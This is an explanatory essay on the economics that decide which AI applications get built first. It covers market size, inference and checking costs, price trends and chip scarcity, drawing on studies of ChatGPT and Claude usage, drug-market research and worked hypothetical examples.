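# What determines which AI applications get built first, and why it matters for safety

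## What it means for an AI application to be built first

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work, but companies turn them into usable tools for some kinds years before others. By late 2026 almost anyone could have a chatbot draft a letter or fix a short program, while robots that do the housework unaided were still in trials. The order matters because early applications change the conditions in which later ones arrive. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the first big changes affect who holds power, how people think about AI and which tools they have, so anyone preparing for a later change needs to know what will have happened before it. For instance, if AI first improves how people find information and coordinate, they will be better equipped for very advanced AI than if AI research speeds up while little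 else has changed.

### Models, capabilities, applications and adoption

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. A model is the trained network. A system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, content filters and web access.

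Developers make a model by training a neural network on billions or trillions of examples. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, whenever the output is wrong. This first round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second round then adapts the model for particular uses.

Much of that second round is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. The scores can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic test of whether the answer is correct. A simulated task with this kind of automatic scorer is called a training environment.

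Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Every use costs money, and "reasoning" models cost more because they write out intermediate steps before they reply.

People may mean several things when they say that AI "can do" something. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program, whether or not anyone sells it. An application is a capability made into a tool that people use for a particular purpose. The gap between the two is easy to underestimate. Language models have passed the bar exam, but *AI as Normal Technology* points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

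Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society over decades, separate four stages: capability, product, early adoption, and the wider adaptation of organisations and laws. In an example from Narayanan's slides, language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, early adoption is individuals making simple apps for themselves, and the last stage is software tailored closely to each person. Each stage is measured differently, from benchmark scores for the model to economic statistics for society, and has its own delays. These delays can be long even when the product costs nothing extra to try. According to their 2025 follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching users to them automatically. Esposito and Zhang's *AI and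 the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds the same separation in older technologies. Electric motors, for example, replaced the old factory drives only gradually, as firms redesigned their layouts and production around them.

"First" here refers to the second of these dates, when customers or the developer's own staff can use the tool for its purpose outside a demonstration. A benchmark score comes too early to count, and wide adoption comes too late because it depends as much on habits and institutions as on what anyone chose to build. It can be hard to tell whether an application has reached this point. 1X already sells a humanoid home robot, NEO, for about $20,000, but a person in a virtual-reality headset operates it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian trade report. The buyer gets a robot body and remote human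 labour, but the AI application, a robot that does the chores by itself, is not yet available.

### The order so far

Conversation, image generation and coding were early AI applications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by the end of 2025, most experts agreed that general-purpose systems could converse fluently in many languages, make realistic pictures and short videos, and write and debug code for narrow tasks. Mathematics also came early, at least as a capability. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts listed household work among the things general-purpose systems could not do.

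The robots have improved since. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published results from 30 homes that were new to its robots, summarised in Salvador (2026), *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots finished 56% of trials at chores such as folding towels and making beds, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. These are the company's own figures, and the robots still failed nearly half the trials. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption to take years.

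In biology, AI software that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, such as AlphaFold 3, is already established, but automated laboratory work is further behind. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes researchers still building these laboratories and teaching the machines to run them. Robots and AI now run some experiments around the clock, from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes students stepping in when the equipment goes wrong.

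*Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing AI applications by the work they do. It starts from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in more than 900 occupations, and breaks compound entries into single actions. For example, it splits "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" into three separate activities. It then arranges the 39,603 activities in a hierarchy, from broad headings such as "act on information" down to items such as "select method".

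The researchers placed two collections on this tree. The first was 13,275 software applications launched between November 2013 and July 2025, taken from an online catalogue called There's an AI for That. The second was the 20.8 million robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted as installed in 2024. A language model, GPT-5.1, matched each software application to the activity closest to its main purpose, and the researchers placed the robots by hand. To check the model's work, seven of the researchers classified 30 of the software applications themselves, and judged the model's choice at least as good as their own about 81% of the time.

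About 92% of the software falls under 6.8% of the activities in the tree, and 20 activities account for more than 35%. Creating information makes up 58%, with images, written content and video among the most common types. Other activities, including authorising, assigning and complying, have no applications.

New AI applications have mostly been built for activities that already had them. The dataset holds 11 applications for 2016, 629 by 2021 and 12,399 by 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of applications grew about sixfold. The range of activities they covered grew much less, by a factor of 1.2 according to one passage of the study and more than 2 according to another. When Cai and colleagues weighted software and robots together by estimated market value, 1.6% of activities accounted for over 60% of the total, and physical work accounted for only 12%.

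These figures count products on offer, with some distortions. The dataset leaves out applications that have since gone inactive, so it undercounts those from the early years. The tree covers only work that people in American occupations already do. The researchers also did not separate tools that do a job from tools that help a person do it. These distortions seem unlikely to produce such an extreme concentration, but small differences between activities deserve little weight.

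Not all physical applications come late. Single-purpose robots that clean floors or weld car bodies have been on sale for many years, and floor cleaners made up 76.7% of the robots installed in 2024, or roughly 16 million machines. Robots that can handle whatever they find in a kitchen are taking longer.

Cai and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some activities have no AI applications while others have many: the technique does not exist yet, it exists but is not profitable, or nobody has noticed the opportunity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) emphasizes the time and money needed to check whether an AI's output is right. The first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Ease of checking explains less well why household robots were not among them, since anyone can see at a glance whether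 a bed is made, so it must be one of several factors.

### When an application is worth building

A simple condition holds the terms together. An application is worth building when

(V − I − C − E) × N > D

V is the value of one completed task to whoever pays for it, I is the inference cost, and C is the checking cost. E is the expected cost of errors, which is the chance that a mistake gets through multiplied by the damage it does. N is the number of tasks over the product's life. D is the development cost, which covers engineers, data, any extra training, and fitting the tool to its users.

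The condition combines two published models. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that compares the cost of doing a task entirely with human labour to the cost of an AI system plus the remaining labour. Engineering, data and training are costs of building the system, while inference costs grow with use. The firm should build when the saving per task (labour saved minus inference), multiplied by the number of tasks, exceeds the cost of building. The terms for checking and errors come from Esposito and Zhang's model, in which an AI-assisted task costs its computing power plus the human hours spent on review and expected correction. A firm hands the task to AI when this total is no higher than the human wage for it. They add that the savings must also cover any fixed cost of integration.

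Li and colleagues also show how much N matters. They applied their model to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to set the accuracy each task needs. If every firm had to build its own system, only about 11% of this work, measured by pay, would be worth automating. The share rises sharply when one supplier serves all the firms that do the same task, because those firms split D. D also depends on the accuracy required, and near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy. However, Li and colleagues count only saved labour as a benefit, so a service that nobody performs today would have no value in their model. V in the condition above is broader and covers anything a buyer will pay for.

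The inequality also implies an order in which applications get built, because its terms change over time. Inference gets cheaper, models make fewer mistakes, and more customers appear. An application becomes worth building when the left side exceeds the right, and other things equal, applications that reach this point earlier get built earlier. The inequality already accounts for capability, because E outweighs every other term when a model cannot do the task. Customers determine V and N, while the supply of data and automatic tests affects C, E and D. Investors also influence the order, because someone has to pay D before the first sale, based on a guess about the other terms. The condition is only a guide to the order, since companies miss opportunities and some build at a loss for years.

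This section uses two imaginary products as examples, and all the numbers are invented. The first is an assistant that fixes software bugs. The second is a monitor that uses clinic and laboratory data to give a health district a weekly report on whether there is an unusual cluster of illness.

| | Code-repair assistant | Outbreak monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One task | one bug repaired | one weekly report for one district |
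| Value (V) | $40 | $400 |
| Inference (I) | $2 | $5 |
| Checking (C) | $6 | $200 |
| Expected errors (E) | $9 | $100 |
| Net gain per task | $23 | $95 |
| Number of tasks (N) | 5,000,000 | 78,000 |
| Total net gain | $115 million | $7.4 million |
| Development (D) | $30 million | $25 million |

Checking a repair means running the program's tests and having an engineer glance at the change. Suppose 3% of repairs still break something, at $300 each time, which gives the $9 per repair. For the monitor, suppose one report in 20 raises an alarm, and each alarm costs $4,000 to investigate because someone has to call clinics and send samples to a laboratory. That averages $200 per report. Suppose also that one report in 2,000 misses a real outbreak, which costs the district $200,000. The 78,000 reports come from 300 districts that subscribe for five years.

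Only the assistant gets built, although the monitor earns four times as much per task. The monitor performs too few tasks. Free inference would raise its total only to $7.8 million, and free checking would raise it to $23 million, still short of the $25 million it costs to develop. But if slightly more than 1,000 districts subscribed instead of 300, the monitor would recover its development cost with every other number unchanged. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make checking cost, already the largest deduction, the main obstacle. Still, it is realistic enough for an application to have few buyers and results that are expensive to confirm.

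Because V is the value to the buyer, the inequality leaves out benefits to anyone else. Catching an outbreak early also protects neighbouring districts and other countries, which pay nothing. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the price. If each report brought outsiders $300 worth of protection, the monitor's total benefit would be about $31 million, and it would be worth building for everyone taken together, even though its developer would still lose money.

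The price also leaves out harm to outsiders. Catalini and colleagues worry about firms that deploy AI agents whose work nobody has properly checked, because the firms keep the gains while the risk is spread over everyone else. If the code-repair assistant also helped attackers, and did outsiders more than $17 of damage for every bug it fixed, society would be better off without it, but its maker would still expect to take in $115 million at a cost of $30 million.

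## What customers pay for

Customers determine two terms in the condition for building an application, the value of a task (V) and the number of tasks (N). The hypothetical outbreak monitor failed this condition because N was too small. The economic theory of directed technical change describes how differences in V and N affect what gets invented. According to this theory, companies aim their research at the technologies that promise the most profit, so the inventions a society gets depend partly on who can pay and how much.

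### Market size and price

Because a company pays the development cost only once, its profit grows with the market. Larger expected profits attract competitors until they no longer expect another project to pay for itself. This produces the market-size effect, in which a large paying market gets more research than a small one, even if the science is equally hard in both.

The price effect favours inventions that save or improve on something expensive. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) describes an example from a 1999 study of air conditioners by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner at the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly any more efficient. Over the next ten years, its cost barely changed and its efficiency improved greatly, which the three economists attributed to higher energy prices.

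Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, put both effects into one model. Suppose an economy has Z skilled workers and L unskilled workers, and inventors can design tools for either group. Write R for the reward from a new tool and p for the price of what a group produces. The relative reward from inventing for skilled workers is

R_Z / R_L = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

where β is a constant between 0 and 1, the workers' share of what production earns. The last term is the market-size effect, since more skilled workers means more buyers for the tool. The term before it is the price effect.

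The two pull against each other. A larger group of skilled workers produces more, which lowers the price of its output and so the value of improving it. How far the price falls depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of worker with the other. With existing technology held fixed, the price term shrinks in proportion to (Z / L)^(−1/σ), which leaves

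R_Z / R_L = k × (Z / L)^(1 − 1/σ)

where k is a constant. Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles relative to unskilled ones. Market size alone would double the relative reward. If σ is 2, the price effect multiplies it by about 0.71, and the reward still rises by 41%. If σ is 0.5, the price effect multiplies it by 0.25, and the reward halves. So the bigger group attracts more invention only when σ is above 1.

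The same forces apply to AI applications, although these do not fit this two-group economy exactly. Programmers are numerous and expensive, and both facts make tools for them more profitable to build. If those tools make software much cheaper, the price effect will start to discourage building more such tools, unless customers respond by buying far more software.

### A test in the drug market

It is hard to show that market size causes invention, because a good invention also creates its own market. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Linn studied drug markets that changed size because American baby boomers were ageing, rather than because of new products. As that generation reached middle age, demand shifted from drugs for the young to drugs for the middle-aged.

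Their model gives a simple rule for how often new drugs appear:

n = δπ − r, or zero if that is negative

Here n is the rate of new drugs for a condition, π is the profit from owning the best one, r is the interest rate, and δ is how productive research on the condition is. The profit rises in proportion to the total income of the people who need the drug. If they have too little money, n is zero and nobody does the research. The economist Michael Kremer explains the shortage of work on malaria this way. The rule can also accommodate the rival view that science, not the market, sets the direction of research, because differences in δ will outweigh differences in π if some conditions are far easier to treat than others.

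To find out which matters more, Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories. They used a survey of about 28,000 Americans a year from 1996 to 1998 to calculate what share of its income each age group spent on each category. Multiplying these fixed shares by each age group's total income over time gave a potential market for each category that could change only because the population and its income had changed. They then compared these potential markets with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000. They compared each category with itself in different five-year periods, so a category in which drugs were always easy to develop could not distort the result.

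When the potential market grew by 1%, the number of new drugs rose by about 6%. Many of these were generics, which are copies of existing drugs. The rise was about 4% for drugs that were not copies, and between 4% and 6% for those with a wholly new active ingredient.

These responses are surprisingly large, apparently because actual use grew faster than the potential market. In a second dataset, a 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of roughly 4% in actual use, so innovation grew about in line with actual use, as the model predicts. Companies also seem to have anticipated this growth, since approval comes 10 to 15 years after research begins, yet new drugs arrived around the time their market grew or a few years before.

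The number of approvals is a poor measure of how useful the extra drugs were, and Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that these may have been less effective than the others. The theory also fits the drug industry unusually well, because patents protect inventors and companies can choose which diseases to work on. Even so, drug research sometimes leads to a product for a different market, as when work on high blood pressure and angina produced Viagra. This happens often with general-purpose AI, since a model that a company improves for programmers may also get better at law or chemistry. The market-size effect should therefore be stronger for applications, which companies build for particular customers, than for the underlying capabilities.

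### The most common uses of chatbots

The largest published study of consumer AI use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It tracks use of the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated system sorted the messages by topic so that no person had to read them. The study covered 1.5 million conversations from a service with 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

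By mid-2025, more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming made up about 4%. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* argues that if writing code is not the dominant use, the value of AI looks quite different from what many people assume. That may be right about value to users, but it does not follow for revenue, because the study covered only consumer plans and counted free and paid messages equally.

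The Economic Index is Anthropic's regular study of how people use its Claude models. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer office tasks, by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. About 35% of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

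Businesses mostly reach the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. In an earlier edition, based on data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations in Claude chat and nearly half of API traffic. API customers also handed over whole tasks more often than chat users did, and just over half of chat use was collaborative.

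Technical work makes up about 4% of messages on consumer ChatGPT, about a sixth of Claude's chat and Cowork conversations, and nearly half of the API traffic. The exact ratios mean little because the three figures use different categories and come from different dates. Claude's users are also unusual, since computing and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of its use but only 4% of American jobs. Still, different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

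Conversation counts also don't show how much computing each conversation takes. Anthropic measures this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and API customers pay by the token. Among work conversations, one that builds an app uses more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. On those figures, building one app uses about as many tokens as 15 explanations. The price per token also depends on the model. Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ran on the company's more expensive Opus models 54% of the time, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork.

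Token use also rises with pay. Conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use around 2.5 times as many tokens. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

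### Where the money comes from

An AI company can earn a lot without being widely used by the general public, as Anthropic has. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026) with the US regulator on 26 October, ahead of its stock-market listing. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that only 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini.

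Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put their share at about 80% before Anthropic's IPO filing became public. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing lists 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000. The filing also puts average spending on Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, at under $75 a month for each user who does not write code. That is a modest price for a business tool, though most people who use a chatbot at home pay nothing.

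The evidence that customers pay most for programming is good but incomplete. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code went on sale in mid-2025, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months, and later passed $2.5 billion. It puts Anthropic's total annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion by late May, so $2.5 billion is less than a fifth of even the February total. But Claude Code's revenue excludes API payments from other companies that build programming tools on Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the company's growth mainly to businesses' demand for its coding abilities.

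OpenAI, by contrast, got about 70% of its recurring revenue from ordinary people using ChatGPT, the Financial Times reported in October 2025, although only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid. A consumer product can evidently support a large AI company if enough people try it. But the subscription revenue comes from the paying minority, whose wishes may not match those of other users.

Strong sales of coding tools do not prove that demand led AI companies to focus on code. Models may have become good at code first because its results are easy to check, and customers may have followed. Acemoglu and Linn solved this problem for drugs by using the baby boom, which shifted demand for reasons unrelated to the technology, but AI has had no comparable shift. Most likely, demand and technical progress reinforced each other. Early models were good enough at code to sell, and the sales funded better ones.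 AI companies also wanted coding tools for their own research.

### Choosing tests by economic weight

The tests that companies set for their models also indicate what they are aiming at. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built a benchmark around the work that contributes most to the economy. They took the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The 44 chosen occupations include software developers, lawyers, nurses and financial managers, and together pay about $3 trillion a year.

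Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan, and typically takes an expert about seven hours. Other people from the same occupation then compare a model's product with the human expert's without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judge its work to be as good as the expert's or better.

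Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, from September 2025, with 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, but working out what needs doing is often the harder part of professional work, so a score of 83% does not mean that a model can do 83% of a job.

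Total pay depends on both the number of workers and their wages, so choosing occupations by total pay comes close to the two effects in Acemoglu's model. It leaves out small occupations, however much other people depend on them. Epidemiologists, the natural users of an outbreak monitor, are not among the 44. This may not hold back their tools much, since a model that can write a good financial report can probably write a decent one about disease. But OpenAI reports GDPval scores when it releases new models, which gives its researchers a reason to improve on GDPval's tasks that nobody has for the tasks it leaves out.

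### AI companions

Some customers want company from a chatbot. Companion services earn money from subscriptions or advertising when people keep returning, so their developers have a reason to build whatever encourages that. These developers may see a shorter conversation as a failure, whereas the developers of a tool that repairs software can satisfy customers by helping them finish sooner.

How common this use is depends on the measure. In the ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection made up about 2% of messages, and games and role play less than 1%. But *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. These findings can both be true, because the ChatGPT study left out users who gave their age as under 18, many teenagers use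 other products, and a survey can count someone as a user even if they send only a few messages a month.

Character.AI was among the best known of these products. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, opened it to the public in 2022, and users could talk with invented characters or make their own. Within months investors valued the company at $1 billion. In August 2024 Google hired both founders back and paid to license the company's technology. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, and other families later sued too. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Character.AI and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. Late that year Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations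 with its characters and offered them interactive stories instead.

Demand brought the product to millions of people within about two years. Lawsuits and the restrictions on minors came later. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for harm to users.

### Does demand measure benefit?

If people choose an application freely and keep using it, the simplest explanation is that it does them some good. On this view, revenue if anything understates the benefit, because so much use is free. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that American users would want about $98 to give up generative AI for a month, or at least $97 billion a year nationally. In a survey of about 9,700 Anthropic users, whose answers the company linked to their actual use, 86% said AI made their work faster, 69% said it made their work better, and 68% said they were learning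 more.

The survey left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so these opinions come from people who like the product enough to use it often. Anthropic adds that skills can erode even while people report learning more. The $98 figure has a different weakness, because people would also ask for a lot of money to give up something they use out of habit and wish they used less.

The opposing view starts from the fact that a market weighs people by what they can spend, so a disease of poor people can attract almost no research while a milder complaint of rich people attracts a great deal. The buyer may also be someone other than the user, as when an employer chooses a tool for its staff. And what a lonely person wants from an AI companion in the moment may differ from what they would choose for the coming year.

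Evidence on this last point is hard to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. But participants largely chose how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

Demand is better evidence of benefit for some applications than for others. A firm that pays for code repair can see whether its software works and cancel if it doesn't, so years of rising spending are a fair sign that the firm benefits. Hours spent with an AI companion are a much weaker sign, because people could be spending them for comfort or out of compulsion. Researchers could help separate the two by paying a random half of a companion's regular users to stop for two months, then comparing how both halves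 are doing at the end.

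## What it costs to run the models

In the condition for building an application, I is the cost of running the model, which the developer subtracts from the value customers place on the task. A software company can usually serve one more user for almost nothing, but an AI company pays for computing every time someone uses its product.

### The cost of one task

AI companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. One finished task costs

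I = (R × p_R + W × p_W) × k / s

R and W are the tokens read and written in one attempt, and p_R and p_W are their prices. k is the number of attempts in each round, since some tools make several and keep the best. The success rate, s, is the chance that a round produces something usable. If half the rounds fail, each success takes two rounds on average. The formula assumes that someone notices the failures, and the cost of noticing them is part of the checking cost.

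On long tasks, an agent (a model that works in many steps and uses tools) reads a great deal because it rereads the record of its work at each step. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows that the model read 28.3 billion tokens during the tests and wrote 275 million, a ratio of about 100 to 1. AI companies keep rereading cheap by storing text the model has already processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for reading new text, $0.20 for reading stored text, and $40 for writing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

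The table applies these prices to a chat answer of about 300 words and to a software task that takes the model a few hours. Developers pay for video by the second, so the third example uses seconds instead of tokens. Its price of $0.10 per second was OpenAI's lowest when it opened its Sora 2 video model to developers in October 2025. The quantities and success rates are invented.

| | Chat answer | Software task | One minute of video |
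|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 | Sora 2 |
| New tokens read | 1,000 | 1 million | – |
| Stored tokens reread | 0 | 59 million | – |
| Output | 400 tokens | 600,000 tokens | 60 seconds |
| Cost of one attempt | $0.006 | $43.80 | $6.00 |
| Attempts per round (k) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Success rate (s) | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Cost of one finished task | $0.007 | $88 | $32 |

The 50% for software is close to the 49.1% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that tests whether a program's maintainers would accept the model's change. Without the discount for stored text, a single attempt would cost more than $500.

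The software task costs as much as 13,000 chat answers, but it may still be the better business. A company pays several hundred dollars for a day of a programmer's work, whereas someone making a video to amuse friends may not want to pay $32 for it. So a high inference cost rules out an application only when the task is worth little.

These are the prices outside developers pay. The AI company's own costs could be lower, if it earns a margin, or higher, if it sells at a loss to win customers.

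### How fast prices have fallen

The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. Its newest estimate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given level of performance fell by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

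The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach that level can briefly charge a premium. Costs also fell faster for mathematics than for games. Epoch AI had earlier found that costs fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, so the new average is near the bottom of the old range. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented that some of the fall may reflect investors covering AI companies' losses rather than cheaper technology.

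A different method gives a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. When Zhu tracked the same model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, its price fell by only about 10% a year. After an adjustment for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about 52% a year (0.73 log points). The adjusted rate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu dropped those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the rate changed by 0.49 log points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

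Much of the gap between the two estimates probably arises because Roodman and Bye's figure fits a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's covers what providers charge across the market. The choice of estimate matters for forecasts. If an application needs performance that costs $10 per task and customers will pay only $1, it becomes affordable in about 11 months at Epoch AI's rate and in a little over three years at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate.

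### Why the cost per task can still rise

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens faster than tokens got cheaper.

The same thing shows up in the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) builds from nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task and took 44 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, cost $6.24 and took 19 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Fable 5.2 cost more because it generated five times as many tokens, although its tokens are 20% cheaper than Astra's were. It also scored higher on the index, with 65 to Astra's 57.

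GPT-6.2 Sol was released less than three months after Astra and matched its score of 57 at about 15% of the cost, roughly $0.94 per task. Over one autumn, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by about 85%, while the cost of the best available performance quadrupled.

Users can often choose how long a model reasons. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort settings. On an older version of the index, with easier tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the highest setting produced 11 times as many tokens as the lowest and raised the score from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added only one point, or less than 2%, but raised the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76. In the formula, longer reasoning pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than the cost. The move to the highest setting didn't do that, so it makes sense only where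 a failure is very expensive.

Agents also take more steps than they used to. On an office-work benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 103 steps per task for Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8. Using a team of agents multiplies the cost again, because each agent reads and writes its own tokens. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand other agents on one job. If each used $2 of tokens, the job would cost over $2,000.

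The best models therefore go first to work where one success is worth a lot. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks. They limited their benchmark to fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, finance, law, cybersecurity and AI research, and left out government and real estate. Their choice reflects the judgement of industry analysts, not a measurement, but it fits the prices. A chip designer can easily justify spending $27 on an attempt, while someone who wants a recipe can't.

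### Sharing out scarce chips

A company with plenty of chips can run every product that earns more than it costs. When chips are scarce, each product also has to earn more than the same chips would earn on anything else. Suppose a group of chips earns $3 an hour after running costs when it makes videos and $10 when it runs coding agents. The video product makes money, but the company earns $7 less for every hour the chips make videos instead of running coding agents.

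Research competes for the same chips and earns no revenue at first. Press reports collected in *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or training runs. Safety research also has to compete for computing.

OpenAI's Sora app is the clearest case of a product closed at least partly for this reason. The app, which made short videos from written descriptions, came out in September 2025 and reached the top of Apple's App Store. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that the company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. A spokesperson also mentioned growing demand for computing, and said the Sora research team would keep working on simulating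 the physical world, to help robots. The Decoder reports that the app closed on 26 April and the service for developers on 24 September, and that OpenAI wanted the computing for coding tools and business customers.

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage of processing power for both research and products at all the leading AI companies. The shortage may not have been OpenAI's only reason for closing Sora. Copyright holders had objected to how Sora used their work, the early excitement had faded, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on fewer things. A company with several reasons for closing a product may prefer to cite the one that makes its other products sound popular. But OpenAI also closed the developer service, whose users paid by the second, which suggests that it had better uses for the chips, and not just that free users cost too much.

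When Claude Fable 5 launched in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that subscribers could use it only until 22 June and would then have to buy credits. Anthropic planned to restore the model to subscriptions once it had the capacity. When access is rationed this way, the people who value the model most keep using it, so a shortage strengthens the incentive to focus on high-paying work.

### Memory for phones and PCs

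Some applications avoid the data centre by running a small model on the user's device. The developer then pays almost nothing per task, the user's data stays private, and the tool works without an internet connection. But the device needs enough memory to hold the model. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes 4 gigabytes, which is all the memory that many cheap phones have.

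In 2026 memory became scarce because data centres were buying so much of it. A manufacturer that pays more for memory can raise the price of its phones and PCs or put less memory in them.

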